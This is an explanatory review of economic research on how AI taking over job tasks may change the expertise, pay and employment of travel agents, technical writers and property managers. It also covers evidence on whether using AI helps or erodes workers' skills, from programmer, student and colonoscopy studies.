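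In a test that closely resembles Anthropic's exercise, Autor and Thompson had a language model label the 1977 tasks as routine or not, then calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all the routine ones. About as many occupations stood to lose expertise as to gain it. This helps explain why computers reduced employment in routine jobs but did not consistently reduce pay.

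The calculation predicted the direction of the changes in expertise and pay, but greatly overstated the size of the change in expertise. An occupation predicted to gain one standard deviation of expertise gained only about 0.05 standard deviations. Even if that is a rate per decade, the total over the whole period is only about a fifth of the predicted change. If Anthropic's exercise overstates changes to a similar degree, the two-year fall for the four technical writing tasks would shrink to a few months.

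The employment result in this test is weaker. Autor and Thompson found no clear relationship until they left out four occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators. Leaving them out makes sense when testing the model, which assumes that every job keeps some work for people. A forecast for travel agents can't rely on that assumption, because they might turn out to be more like telephone operators than inventory clerks.

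### The number of tasks lost also matters

Anthropic suggests that, if schooling can stand in for expertise, the theory might predict lower pay and higher employment for travel agents and technical writers, and the reverse for real estate managers. This leaves out half of the historical results, because Autor and Thompson also found that occupations shrink when they lose tasks, however much expertise those tasks require. They interpret a loss of tasks as reducing demand for the occupation, and a fall in required expertise as increasing the supply of people who can do it.

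Losing tasks can easily affect employment more than a change in expertise does. In their estimates for task removal, which leave out the four collapsed occupations, employment is about 13% lower in an occupation that loses a tenth of its tasks over a decade. Expertise would have to fall by about 0.2 standard deviations to offset that. The largest average change in any of the twelve broad groups was 0.03 standard deviations per decade, although some individual occupations must have changed more. The estimated effect of lost tasks on pay was also negative, but too imprecise to be sure of.

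For travel agents and technical writers, both effects point to lower pay, but one would raise employment and the other would lower it. For property managers, both point to lower employment, while the effect on pay is uncertain. History supports the prediction of lower pay for travel agents more strongly than the prediction of higher employment.

### Where the step from Claude's tasks to wages is weak

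Occupations that require more schooling don't always score higher on expertise. In 1980, the occupations of American workers with a postgraduate degree scored on average only half a standard deviation higher than those of workers who hadn't finished high school. Autor and Thompson score dental assistants higher than computer scientists. A property manager's negotiations may well require more schooling than the bookkeeping, as Anthropic assumes, but score lower on expertise when it is measured by vocabulary. The theory would then predict the opposite of what schooling suggests for that job.

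Another weakness is that Anthropic compares averages, whereas in the theory the hardest remaining task decides who can enter. Autor and Thompson also use averages when they test their model, and they acknowledge the mismatch. It may not matter for technical writers, since Claude covers the two hardest of their four quoted tasks. But a lawyer's job becomes no easier to enter if it loses research and drafting but still requires arguing in court, even if the average difficulty of the remaining tasks falls. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also finds that changes in pay follow a job's most expert task if the price of expertise stays the same.

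The theory also assumes that demand is *elastic*, meaning that a fall in price brings a more than proportional increase in sales. A travel agency that can serve customers at half the cost would have to attract more than twice as many to need more agents. If its customers don't even double, it needs fewer agents, however many people now qualify for the job. Autor and Thompson concede that inelastic demand could also explain what happened to accounting clerks, because software may have let fewer clerks do all the accounts that businesses needed. Demand for technical writing seems unlikely to grow that much either, since a product needs only so many manuals.

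Finally, the remaining tasks have to stay together in one job. Autor and Thompson give the example of expense claims, which professionals file themselves because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. Nothing like that ties ticketing to trip planning, so once Claude does the planning, an agency could move payments to its website and abolish the job.

Firms can redraw the boundaries of a job in other ways. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that firms combine into tasks and jobs, weighing the gains from specialisation against the cost of coordinating more people. Gans shows that protecting a senior job's bundle of tasks can preserve that job while a less expert one disappears. For example, a property company might keep its managers and dismiss the assistant who kept their records. The managers' work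 would look much the same, and the job loss would appear in a different occupation.

### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

Some economists don't expect pay to fall when machines take over a job's skilled tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models jobs in which one badly done task can spoil the rest. The qualities of the tasks multiply, and workers divide a fixed amount of time between the tasks that machines don't do. Partial automation can raise pay because workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, which are the bottlenecks.

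The newsletter essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* by aleximas sets out a simple version. Suppose a job has four tasks, each done with quality q, so that output is q⁴. A machine takes over two of them with quality m. The worker now has twice as much time for each of the other two, which doubles their quality, and output becomes

m × m × 2q × 2q = 4m²q²

This exceeds q⁴ whenever m is greater than q/2, so a machine just over half as good as the worker would increase output, and typically the worker's pay.

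This version assumes that the worker is equally productive at every task and that nobody is shut out for lack of expertise. It would allow a raise even for a travel agent left with tickets and payments, which is hard to believe if thousands of other people could do the same work. A bottleneck should raise pay only if few people can handle it, which is more plausible for a property manager's negotiations.

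Higher pay also doesn't guarantee more jobs. In aleximas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day until automation lets each of them make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. Employers also gain most from automating the last task in a job, because that saves them the whole salary. Pay could therefore rise for years as tasks are automated one by one, and then the job could disappear quite suddenly.

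Anthropic tested a related idea in its forecast of productivity growth, which depends on how easily work can shift between tasks. It combined the speed-ups within each occupation as follows:

S = (w₁s₁^ρ + w₂s₂^ρ + … + wₙsₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here s is the speed-up on a task, w is its share of working time, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements and the slow ones limit the overall speed-up. When σ is above 1, tasks are substitutes and workers can specialise in what AI speeds up most. When σ is 1, the formula becomes a weighted geometric average.

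If a job has two tasks that each fill half the day and one becomes four times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.6 times as fast when σ is 0.5, twice as fast when it is 1, and about 2.2 times as fast when it is 1.5. Across the economy, before allowing for Claude's failures, productivity growth would rise by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year when σ is 0.5, 1.8 points when it is 1, and 2.2 to 2.6 points when it is 1.5.

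Anthropic tried several values of σ and did not estimate the true one, so the calculation shows only how much the productivity gain depends on σ. It also doesn't predict anyone's pay. But the smallest productivity gain comes at σ = 0.5, which is also the value at which bottlenecks matter most. Slow productivity growth could therefore come with higher pay for the people who do the tasks Claude can't.

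### Different outcomes for people in the same job

Autor and Thompson's scale ranks all workers in a single order, but people are good at different things. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, a paper from the research institute RFBerlin, give each worker a separate skill level for each kind of task. When AI takes over a task, workers spend more time on the others. Pay tends to fall for those who were best at the lost task and rise for those who were better at the rest. If AI took over document processing at a law firm, a lawyer who excels at it would lose pay, while a colleague who excels with clients would gain.

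To quantify this, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. Workers spend more than half their time on one kind in only 2% of occupations. The researchers then inferred people's skills from a long-running American survey that follows the same people from job to job. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, for instance, the researchers can estimate that person's coding skill from their pay as an engineer, and then their writing skill from their pay as an economist.

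In a simulation where language models automated the information-processing tasks most exposed to them, many office workers who were strongest at those tasks left for other occupations and took large pay cuts. Colleagues who were better with customers or at coordinating work stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who entered these jobs from outside, because weak information-processing skills had previously kept them out.

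Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose in the simulation, largely because different people now held the jobs. Property managers' average pay could rise for the same reason, even if a manager who was hired for careful bookkeeping and dislikes negotiating might be worse off in an upskilled job. The simulation's results are projections, and Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output constant, so they leave out any fall in price as the work gets cheaper.

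Other models, going back to the work of the economist Luis Garicano, describe how a firm divides up knowledge. Front-line staff deal with common problems and pass the hard ones to specialists. If AI gives the specialists' advice cheaply, the firm can hire front-line staff who know less. A travel agency might put a beginner at the desk and have Claude answer the questions about visas or rail passes that once went to a senior colleague. The beginner's tasks would be the same as before, so a task-removal exercise would not show the change. Autor and Thompson note that in recent models of this kind, AI may help the more knowledgeable workers and lower the pay of the less knowledgeable.

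Anthropic cites a 2020 study in which the economist Michael Webb used patents to identify technologies that automate particular job tasks. After these technologies appeared, employment and pay both fell in the exposed occupations. This contradicts the idea that employment and pay always move in opposite directions, but it fits what Autor and Thompson found for the number of tasks. Because Webb's result averages over all exposed jobs, it could hide differences between those that lost hard tasks and those that lost easy ones.

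### What would tell the explanations apart

The table shows what each approach predicts would happen if Claude took over the tasks in Anthropic's exercise. Except in the first row, the predictions for these two jobs are inferences from the general results.

| Approach | Travel agents | Property managers |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and Thompson, expertise only | Pay falls, employment rises | Pay rises, employment falls |
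| Autor and Thompson, counting lost tasks too | Pay falls, employment could go either way | Employment falls, pay could go either way |
| Gans and Goldfarb | Pay can rise; employment depends on demand | Pay can rise; employment depends on demand |
| Freund and Mann | The best planners lose, others may gain | The best bookkeepers lose, others may gain |
| Webb | Pay and employment fall | Pay and employment fall |

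Property managers are a poor test because higher pay and fewer workers would fit the expertise theory but also, if demand doesn't grow, the bottleneck theory. The accounting clerks' history is ambiguous in the same way. Jobs that lose their expert tasks are more informative, because it is hard to explain more workers at lower pay unless the job became easier to enter. The inventory clerks are therefore better evidence for Autor and Thompson's theory than the accounting clerks.

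For travel agents and technical writers, a rise in pay among those who remain would count against the expertise theory, provided the same people were earning more. A fall in both pay and employment would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the loss of tasks outweighed the easier entry, or that customers had stopped using agents and were planning trips themselves. Automation would be the likelier cause if agencies sold as many trips as before with fewer agents, whereas a collapse in sales would probably mean that customers had left.

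Data on who gets hired would be more direct evidence than data on pay. If the job now requires less expertise, agencies should be hiring people with less training and experience than before, and hiring them from lower-paid jobs. Firms that use AI in place of a senior colleague's advice should also hire such people, even where the job's tasks haven't changed. Testing Freund and Mann's account would require tracking the same workers for several years, with some measure of what each was good at beforehand, to see whether the best trip planners are the ones who leave.

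## What wages, hiring and job postings show since 2022

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists can now check these predictions against about four years of pay and hiring data. The most direct check is *AI, Automation, and Expertise* (2026) by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey, who compared hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release. They looked at how many of an occupation's tasks AI could help with and, unlike most other studies, at whether those tasks were the more expert or the less expert ones.

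### Pay moved as the theory predicts, but employment did not

*Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (King's College London, 2026) reports that job advertisements fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Klein Teeselink, an economist at the college, said in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026) that salaries rose in jobs whose less expert tasks were exposed, relative to jobs with as many exposed tasks but more expert ones. The college gives the example of a human resources specialist who leaves the paperwork to AI and concentrates on difficult staff relations, much as a property manager would keep the negotiations. Its opposite example is the junior software engineer, whose specialised work AI can now do.

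The effect on pay seems to be small. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes wages as slightly higher over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and Klein Teeselink calls the evidence early. A gap between two groups can open because one gains or because the other loses. King's College London describes both, with wages rising in one group and falling in the other. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the AI company Cohere, mentions only stagnating wages where the expert tasks are exposed.

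Lund and colleagues report that only the exposure of expert tasks predicted job loss, which goes against Autor and Thompson's prediction that a job gains workers when it loses its expert tasks. These jobs may have lost so many tasks that employment fell even though they became easier to enter, as could happen in Autor and Thompson's historical estimates. Employers may also stop advertising long before people from other occupations notice that a job has become easier to get. On the evidence so far, travel agents and technical writers have more reason to expect lower pay than more jobs.

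Klein Teeselink and Carey's main measure of exposure describes what AI could do, which may differ from what employers use it for. It is based on Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings of O*NET tasks. Klein Teeselink and Carey used the version that Piergiovanni Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues describe in *Across the Atlantic*. In this version, a task counts fully if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, half if that would require additional software, and otherwise not at all.

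Employers can also cut hiring before they give AI any tasks. In a separate study of Britain, Klein Teeselink found less hiring and lower salaries in the firms and occupations most exposed to AI, but told Singh that this might reflect uncertainty. A firm that doesn't know whether it will need someone in three years may not advertise the post. Job advertisements fell further in countries with stricter employment protection, where a mistaken hire is harder to undo, which fits this explanation. Lund and colleagues caution that 39 countries are too few to be confident about such differences.

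### A count of jobs on each side

The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), from the consultancy PwC, covers more than a billion job advertisements. It divides 380 job categories by their exposure to AI and by whether AI raises or lowers the expertise they require. Anthropic's January report has no count of this kind.

| Effect of AI | Job categories | Share of advertised jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the expertise required | 125 | 52% |
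| Raises the expertise required | 74 | 22% |
| Low exposure | 181 | 26% |

AI lowers the expertise required in 63% of the exposed categories, and these categories account for 70% of the advertisements. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that deskilling is more common than upskilling, though the upskilled group is larger than the phrase "rarer few" in Anthropic's summary suggests.

PwC used a different method. Its experts rated how well ten kinds of AI application could perform each of 52 human abilities, such as deductive reasoning, and combined these ratings with how much each occupation needs those abilities. PwC took the expertise rankings from Klein Teeselink's research, so its count does not independently confirm that work. The count also describes a potential change, because nobody checked whether the advertised jobs had become easier to do.

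The barometer gives some further evidence against the prediction about employment. According to Human Resources Online's *AI is splitting the job market in two* (2026), jobs in which AI raises the required expertise are growing faster than jobs it makes easier for non-experts, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. But professional jobs might have grown faster without AI, and comparing growth rates doesn't rule that out.

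### What an exposure score leaves out

Suppose a job has four tasks that take equal time, one much harder than the rest. The job's exposure is 25% whether AI can do only the hard task or only one of the easy ones. A study that compares occupations by this percentage can show whether AI affects pay, but it puts travel agents and property managers in the same group.

Anthropic's own labour-market paper has this limitation, although its measure of exposure draws on what people do with Claude. Steele and Cruz explain how it works. A task scores zero if it rarely appears in work-related Claude traffic, or if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings put it below one half. Every other task scores

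exposure = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share

where the automated share is the proportion of the task's use that counts as automation. A task that people delegate 60% of the time scores 0.8, and one that they only ever do with Claude's help scores 0.5. Anthropic then averages the scores over each occupation's tasks, weighted by working time. The results range from 0 to 0.73, with an average of 0.08.

Anthropic's measure separates delegation from assistance, which matters for predicting job losses, but its formula has no term for skill. Property managers who delegate their bookkeeping could get the same score as travel agents who delegate their trip planning. Researchers could tell these cases apart by combining the measure with Anthropic's predictions of how much education each task requires.

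Steele and Cruz add that weighting by working time made little difference to Anthropic's scores. Piergiovanni Bagnoli and colleagues found the same for the older ratings, whose weighted and unweighted scores had a correlation of 0.97. These findings are reassuring for comparisons between occupations, but they provide little evidence on whether time weights would change the January result, which depends on the difference between tasks in the same job.

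The ratings are less reliable than their wide use suggests. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer AI models apply Eloundou and colleagues' instructions to the same tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, and that the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels. Lund and colleagues note that the disagreement was greatest for supervisory roles and for jobs that combine mental and physical work. The job of a property manager who both runs a budget and inspects a building seems to be an example.

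### Lower pay and fewer moves in American office work

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from American industries that depend on knowledge work. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) tracks occupations in information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative services. It uses official pay statistics from 2018 to 2025 and data up to June 2026 from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles online professional profiles and job advertisements. The table compares an occupation near the top of the exposure scale (the 90th percentile) with one near the bottom (the 10th).

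| Outcome | Difference associated with high exposure |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay of all workers, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay offered in advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay in junior posts, 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay in mid-level posts, 2026 | −3.2% |
| Workers moving directly to another job each year | −2.8 percentage points |

All these figures are relative, so pay in an exposed occupation may have risen, but by less than elsewhere. Employment showed no detectable change, and neither did the share of workers who left a job and stayed out of work. Azar and colleagues also found no statistically significant fall in pay for senior posts.

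Azar and colleagues conclude that exposed workers have fewer good alternatives, which lets employers pay them less. Moves between jobs fell by about 29%, and workers' decisions to leave depended less on pay than before. This differs from Autor and Thompson's explanation, in which pay falls because more people can do the job. If easier entry were the main cause, exposed occupations should have grown. Azar and colleagues also found that changes in workers' average education and experience do not explain the fall in pay, so an influx of less qualified people is probably not the main reason either.

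Still, these results do not refute the expertise theory. Azar and colleagues measured exposure by the share of a job's tasks that Eloundou and colleagues counted as exposed, so their exposed group mixes jobs that would lose hard tasks with jobs that would lose easy ones. Employment could be growing in the first kind and shrinking in the second, with no change in the total. The average is easier to interpret for pay, because if most exposed jobs lose expert tasks, as Anthropic's and PwC's results both suggest, pay across the group should be lower under the theory.

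The fall in job moves could also explain some of the 6.1% fall in job advertisements that Klein Teeselink and Carey found. In an occupation of 1,000 people, a drop of 2.8 percentage points means that 28 fewer people leave for another job each year. Their employers then have up to 28 fewer vacancies to advertise, even if the occupation stays the same size.

Azar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hampole and co-authors that also found only small overall effects on employment. One possible reason is how exposure is spread across a job's tasks. Someone who hands over a single task completely can spend the time on the others, whereas someone who gets slightly faster at everything has no particular task to move to. An occupation's average exposure can be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one applies.

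Some studies have not found a fall in pay. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which builds a comparison group from less exposed occupations with similar earlier trends. A Finnish study that Piergiovanni Bagnoli and colleagues cite found hardly any difference in pay or employment over the first two years. The later American data may show an effect that took time to appear, since employers adjust starting pay sooner than the pay of existing staff, but this would not explain why earnings rose at first.

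### Fewer young workers

The best-known result on employment is about early-career workers. Steele and Cruz report that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of younger workers had fallen by up to 13% in the occupations most exposed to full automation. Piergiovanni Bagnoli and colleagues add that employers mainly employed fewer young workers rather than cutting their pay.

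Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen combined Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with Anthropic's usage data, which let them distinguish tasks that people delegate to Claude from tasks they do with its help. Like Anthropic's later measure, this distinction does not show whether the delegated tasks were the hard ones.

Piergiovanni Bagnoli and colleagues found a similar pattern at large firms in the United States and the European Union between January 2021 and October 2025. They compared groups of workers within the same firm so that a company's general troubles would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Early-career employment fell after 2022 in both regions, and it fell further in the groups more exposed to AI.

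These losses fit either pattern in Anthropic's result. If the junior staff did the simpler work, AI may be taking the routine tasks, and the remaining senior staff would have a more demanding job on average. But King's College London uses junior software engineers as its example of workers who lose specialised tasks, because even beginners need training to write code. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to know what work the juniors did before the losses.

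Azar and colleagues found that starting pay in junior posts fell for people of all ages, including those over 40, but did not fall significantly for any age group in senior posts. This suggests that the work matters more than the worker's age, and that AI is affecting the tasks or the bargaining position that come with a junior post.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. It spread shortly before generative AI and makes training new staff harder, so firms might hire fewer beginners because of it. Steele and Cruz describe a study by Lambert and Schindler (2026) of job advertisements and new hires in four English-speaking countries, which found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. The two are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home tend to be jobs that AI can help with (the correlation in that study was 0.7). Azar and colleagues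 accounted for remote work and still found lower pay in exposed occupations, but they studied wages and a different set of workers.

Timing is also a problem, because most of these studies treat ChatGPT's release as the moment when AI began to matter and compare exposed jobs before and after it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) warns against this because exposed jobs were already weakening by then. Klein Teeselink told Singh that in Britain the more and less exposed groups had followed similar paths until the release and diverged only gradually afterwards. This makes the British comparison stronger on this point, though a gradual divergence could still have more than one cause.

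Firms can adopt AI and hire juniors at the same time, which averages for exposed occupations can hide. The payments company Ramp and Revelio Labs examined nearly 22,000 firms and found that the third that spent most on AI, about $33 per employee a month, had 10.2% more staff two years after they started. Entry-level jobs accounted for most of the growth. Steele and Cruz doubt that such small sums could have caused the growth, and growing firms may buy more of everything, including AI.

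### German workers with and without expert jobs

In *AI in Demand*, Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025) studied whose earnings rise in Germany when local employers want AI skills. They linked job advertisements to official earnings records for 2017 to 2023 and measured exposure as the share of vacancies in a worker's occupation and commuting area that called for AI skills. They based their estimates on changes in national demand to avoid mistaking a local boom for an effect of AI.

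When the share of AI vacancies doubled, there was no clear effect on average earnings or days in work. But the earnings of workers in the most complex jobs rose by 0.65%, or about €403 a year, while those of other workers fell by up to 0.3%. Workers in the most complex jobs make up only 16% of the full-time workforce, which helps explain why their gains don't show up in the average. The lowest-paid tenth lost 3.9% of their earnings and worked eight fewer days a year.

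This result may not conflict with the American finding that AI exposure lowers pay in knowledge work, because the two use different measures. Job ads for people who can build or use AI show that employers in an area are investing in it, whereas an occupation may have many exposed tasks but no such employers. Most of the German period also came before ChatGPT, so the results apply more to earlier kinds of AI than to language models.

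The study also doesn't show which tasks AI took over. Storm and colleagues classify whole jobs as expert or non-expert, while Anthropic's question is about the harder and easier tasks within one job. They come closest to that question when they compare experts with one another. Gains were larger in jobs with a mix of mental tasks, such as accounting and auditing, and in jobs that involve dealing with people, such as sales. In jobs built mainly around analysis, such as software development, they found suggestive signs that AI was replacing some of the analysis. So an expert may gain from AI as long as the job includes other valuable work, which is also the hope for property managers.

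### The three occupations in Anthropic's example

Online booking and AI both threaten the ticketing and payment work that Anthropic's exercise leaves to travel agents. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rated how easily AI could learn each O*NET task by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system practises a task and receives a reward when the result is good. They had an AI model give zero to tasks that need a human body and score the rest on eight features, including whether software can check the result and whether a computer can simulate the setting. Travel agents scored 71.6 out of 100, the sixth-highest of 894 occupations, compared with an average of 29.

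A score this high suggests that no large part of the job is safe. The score is an average weighted by each task's importance, so the job could not score above 50 if tasks with half the weight scored zero. Issuing tickets and taking payments also seem well suited to this kind of training, because a booking either goes through or fails. The researchers warn that their index shows where pressure may build up and does not forecast employment, which also depends on costs and on how much demand grows.

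Changes in official pay and employment figures for the three occupations would be weak evidence for or against Anthropic's result. Online booking was taking customers from travel agents long before Claude existed. Travel collapsed in 2020 and then recovered, so employment could rise after 2022 even if AI were doing more of the planning. Technical writers depend heavily on technology companies, whose hiring has its own booms and slumps. Interest rates affect property managers through sales, construction and the cost of the loans they negotiate.

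The official pay survey that Azar and colleagues used covers employers' payrolls, so it also misses self-employed travel agents and property managers. An agent who leaves an agency to work alone disappears from the figures, just like one who has lost all their customers.

Comparing occupations within an industry removes some of these influences. Azar and colleagues did this by controlling for each industry's year-to-year changes. Property managers, for example, would be compared with other real estate workers, who face the same interest rates. The method would work less well for travel agents, because online booking replaces the agent but leaves an agency's accountant with much the same work. If agents' pay fell relative to the accountant's, the cause could be either booking sites or AI, and the wage data alone would not show which.

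## Whether workers lose or gain skill when AI does part of their job

To find out whether a travel agent who has used Claude for two years could still plan a trip without it, researchers have to test people without the AI, preferably against others who never had it. Pay and hiring figures can't replace such a test, and neither can workers' own reports of how much they are learning. Several teams have run these tests, mostly with students, programmers and doctors. Some found that AI left people less able to work alone, and others found the opposite.

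### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme with 52 programmers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A randomly chosen half could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

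Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The difference in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

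The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Programmers also need debugging skills to check code that an AI has written.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
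|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups in the last three rows did about as well as people without AI, or better. Asking only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than delegating everything. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have done well because they were keener to learn.

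The experiment measured a failure to learn something new, not the loss of an old skill. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and nobody tested whether their existing Python skills had declined.

### Why other experiments find that AI helps people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with 211 American undergraduates. The students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that smaller gap could more easily be due to chance.

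The instructions might explain the difference. The model doesn't, because both experiments used GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin asked programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their results. With AI, the students spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. An employee with a deadline is probably more like the programmers than the students.

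How people used the AI mattered here too. Most of the students who used it asked for explanations, while 9%, or about seven people, had it do the work for them. Graders rated the first essays from this small group 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. When everyone wrote a second essay unaided a week later, that advantage had disappeared. This result is weak by itself because the group was so small.

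Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four, steering learners away from ready-made answers raised their later scores. In one, a trial with roughly 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students then did 17% worse in an exam without AI than students who had never had access. A version of the tool that gave teacher-designed hints largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

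Even when workers who have used AI later do better without it, the reason can be unclear. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students. Those who had used AI to pull together their legal sources also did better on the next step, a legal analysis without AI. They may have reasoned better or just started with a better summary of the law. When all the students later used AI to revise their memos, some of the strongest drafts got worse.

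Augmentation in Anthropic's usage records is not a reliable sign of learning. It includes having Claude check finished work, and the programmers who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code had the lowest scores of all. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues more broadly that it is much easier to see people using skills they already have in such records than to see them acquiring new ones.

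### Whether experienced doctors lose a skill

The best-known evidence that AI weakens an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen and used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

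In the three months before AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and searched less carefully when it was off.

Poland suspended its national screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the extra workload could explain the result.

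The study's other figures give a further reason for doubt. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. In 20 earlier trials, this kind of software had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection whether the software was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for workload. Another explanation they offer is that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already become less careful.

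The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm before, during and after a period with AI, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the rate afterwards was about the same as before once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

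Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, so they may have been less attentive on the days without it, and their attention might have recovered if the software had been removed permanently. In that case, the Polish result would reflect a lapse in attention more than a loss of skill. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate effect, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

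*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, even though the effect is widely discussed.

### How much AI helps less experienced workers

The usual evidence on the other side is a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced barely changed. Later experiments with management consultants and with 4,867 software developers also found larger gains for people who started out weaker or had less experience.

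In data on more than 160,000 developers, however, the gains from AI went mainly to experienced ones. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs who received business advice from an AI, those who were already doing well gained and the others did worse. Perhaps an assistant helps beginners most when they can use its answer unchanged, as with a standard customer query, and helps experts most when someone has to judge which of its suggestions are good.

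A new support agent who resolves a third more issues with the AI might know more, or might be passing on the AI's answers. Contractor and Reyes say the customer-support study includes some evidence that agents learned. Cruces and colleagues tested for learning in a more varied group of 1,174 Argentine adults. They asked them to diagnose a business problem for an imaginary boss, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1, and then asked everyone about the problem again without the assistant.

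Without AI, people with more education outscored the rest by 0.55 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was 0.14, about a quarter as large. In the follow-up, less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 higher than similarly educated people who had not, but better-educated AI users again outscored them, by 0.20. People who used AI heavily wrote good answers whether or not they made much effort themselves, but they did well in the follow-up only if they had also worked at the problem.

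The follow-up came immediately and concerned the same problem, so it shows that people had understood the answer, but not that they could solve a different problem a month later.

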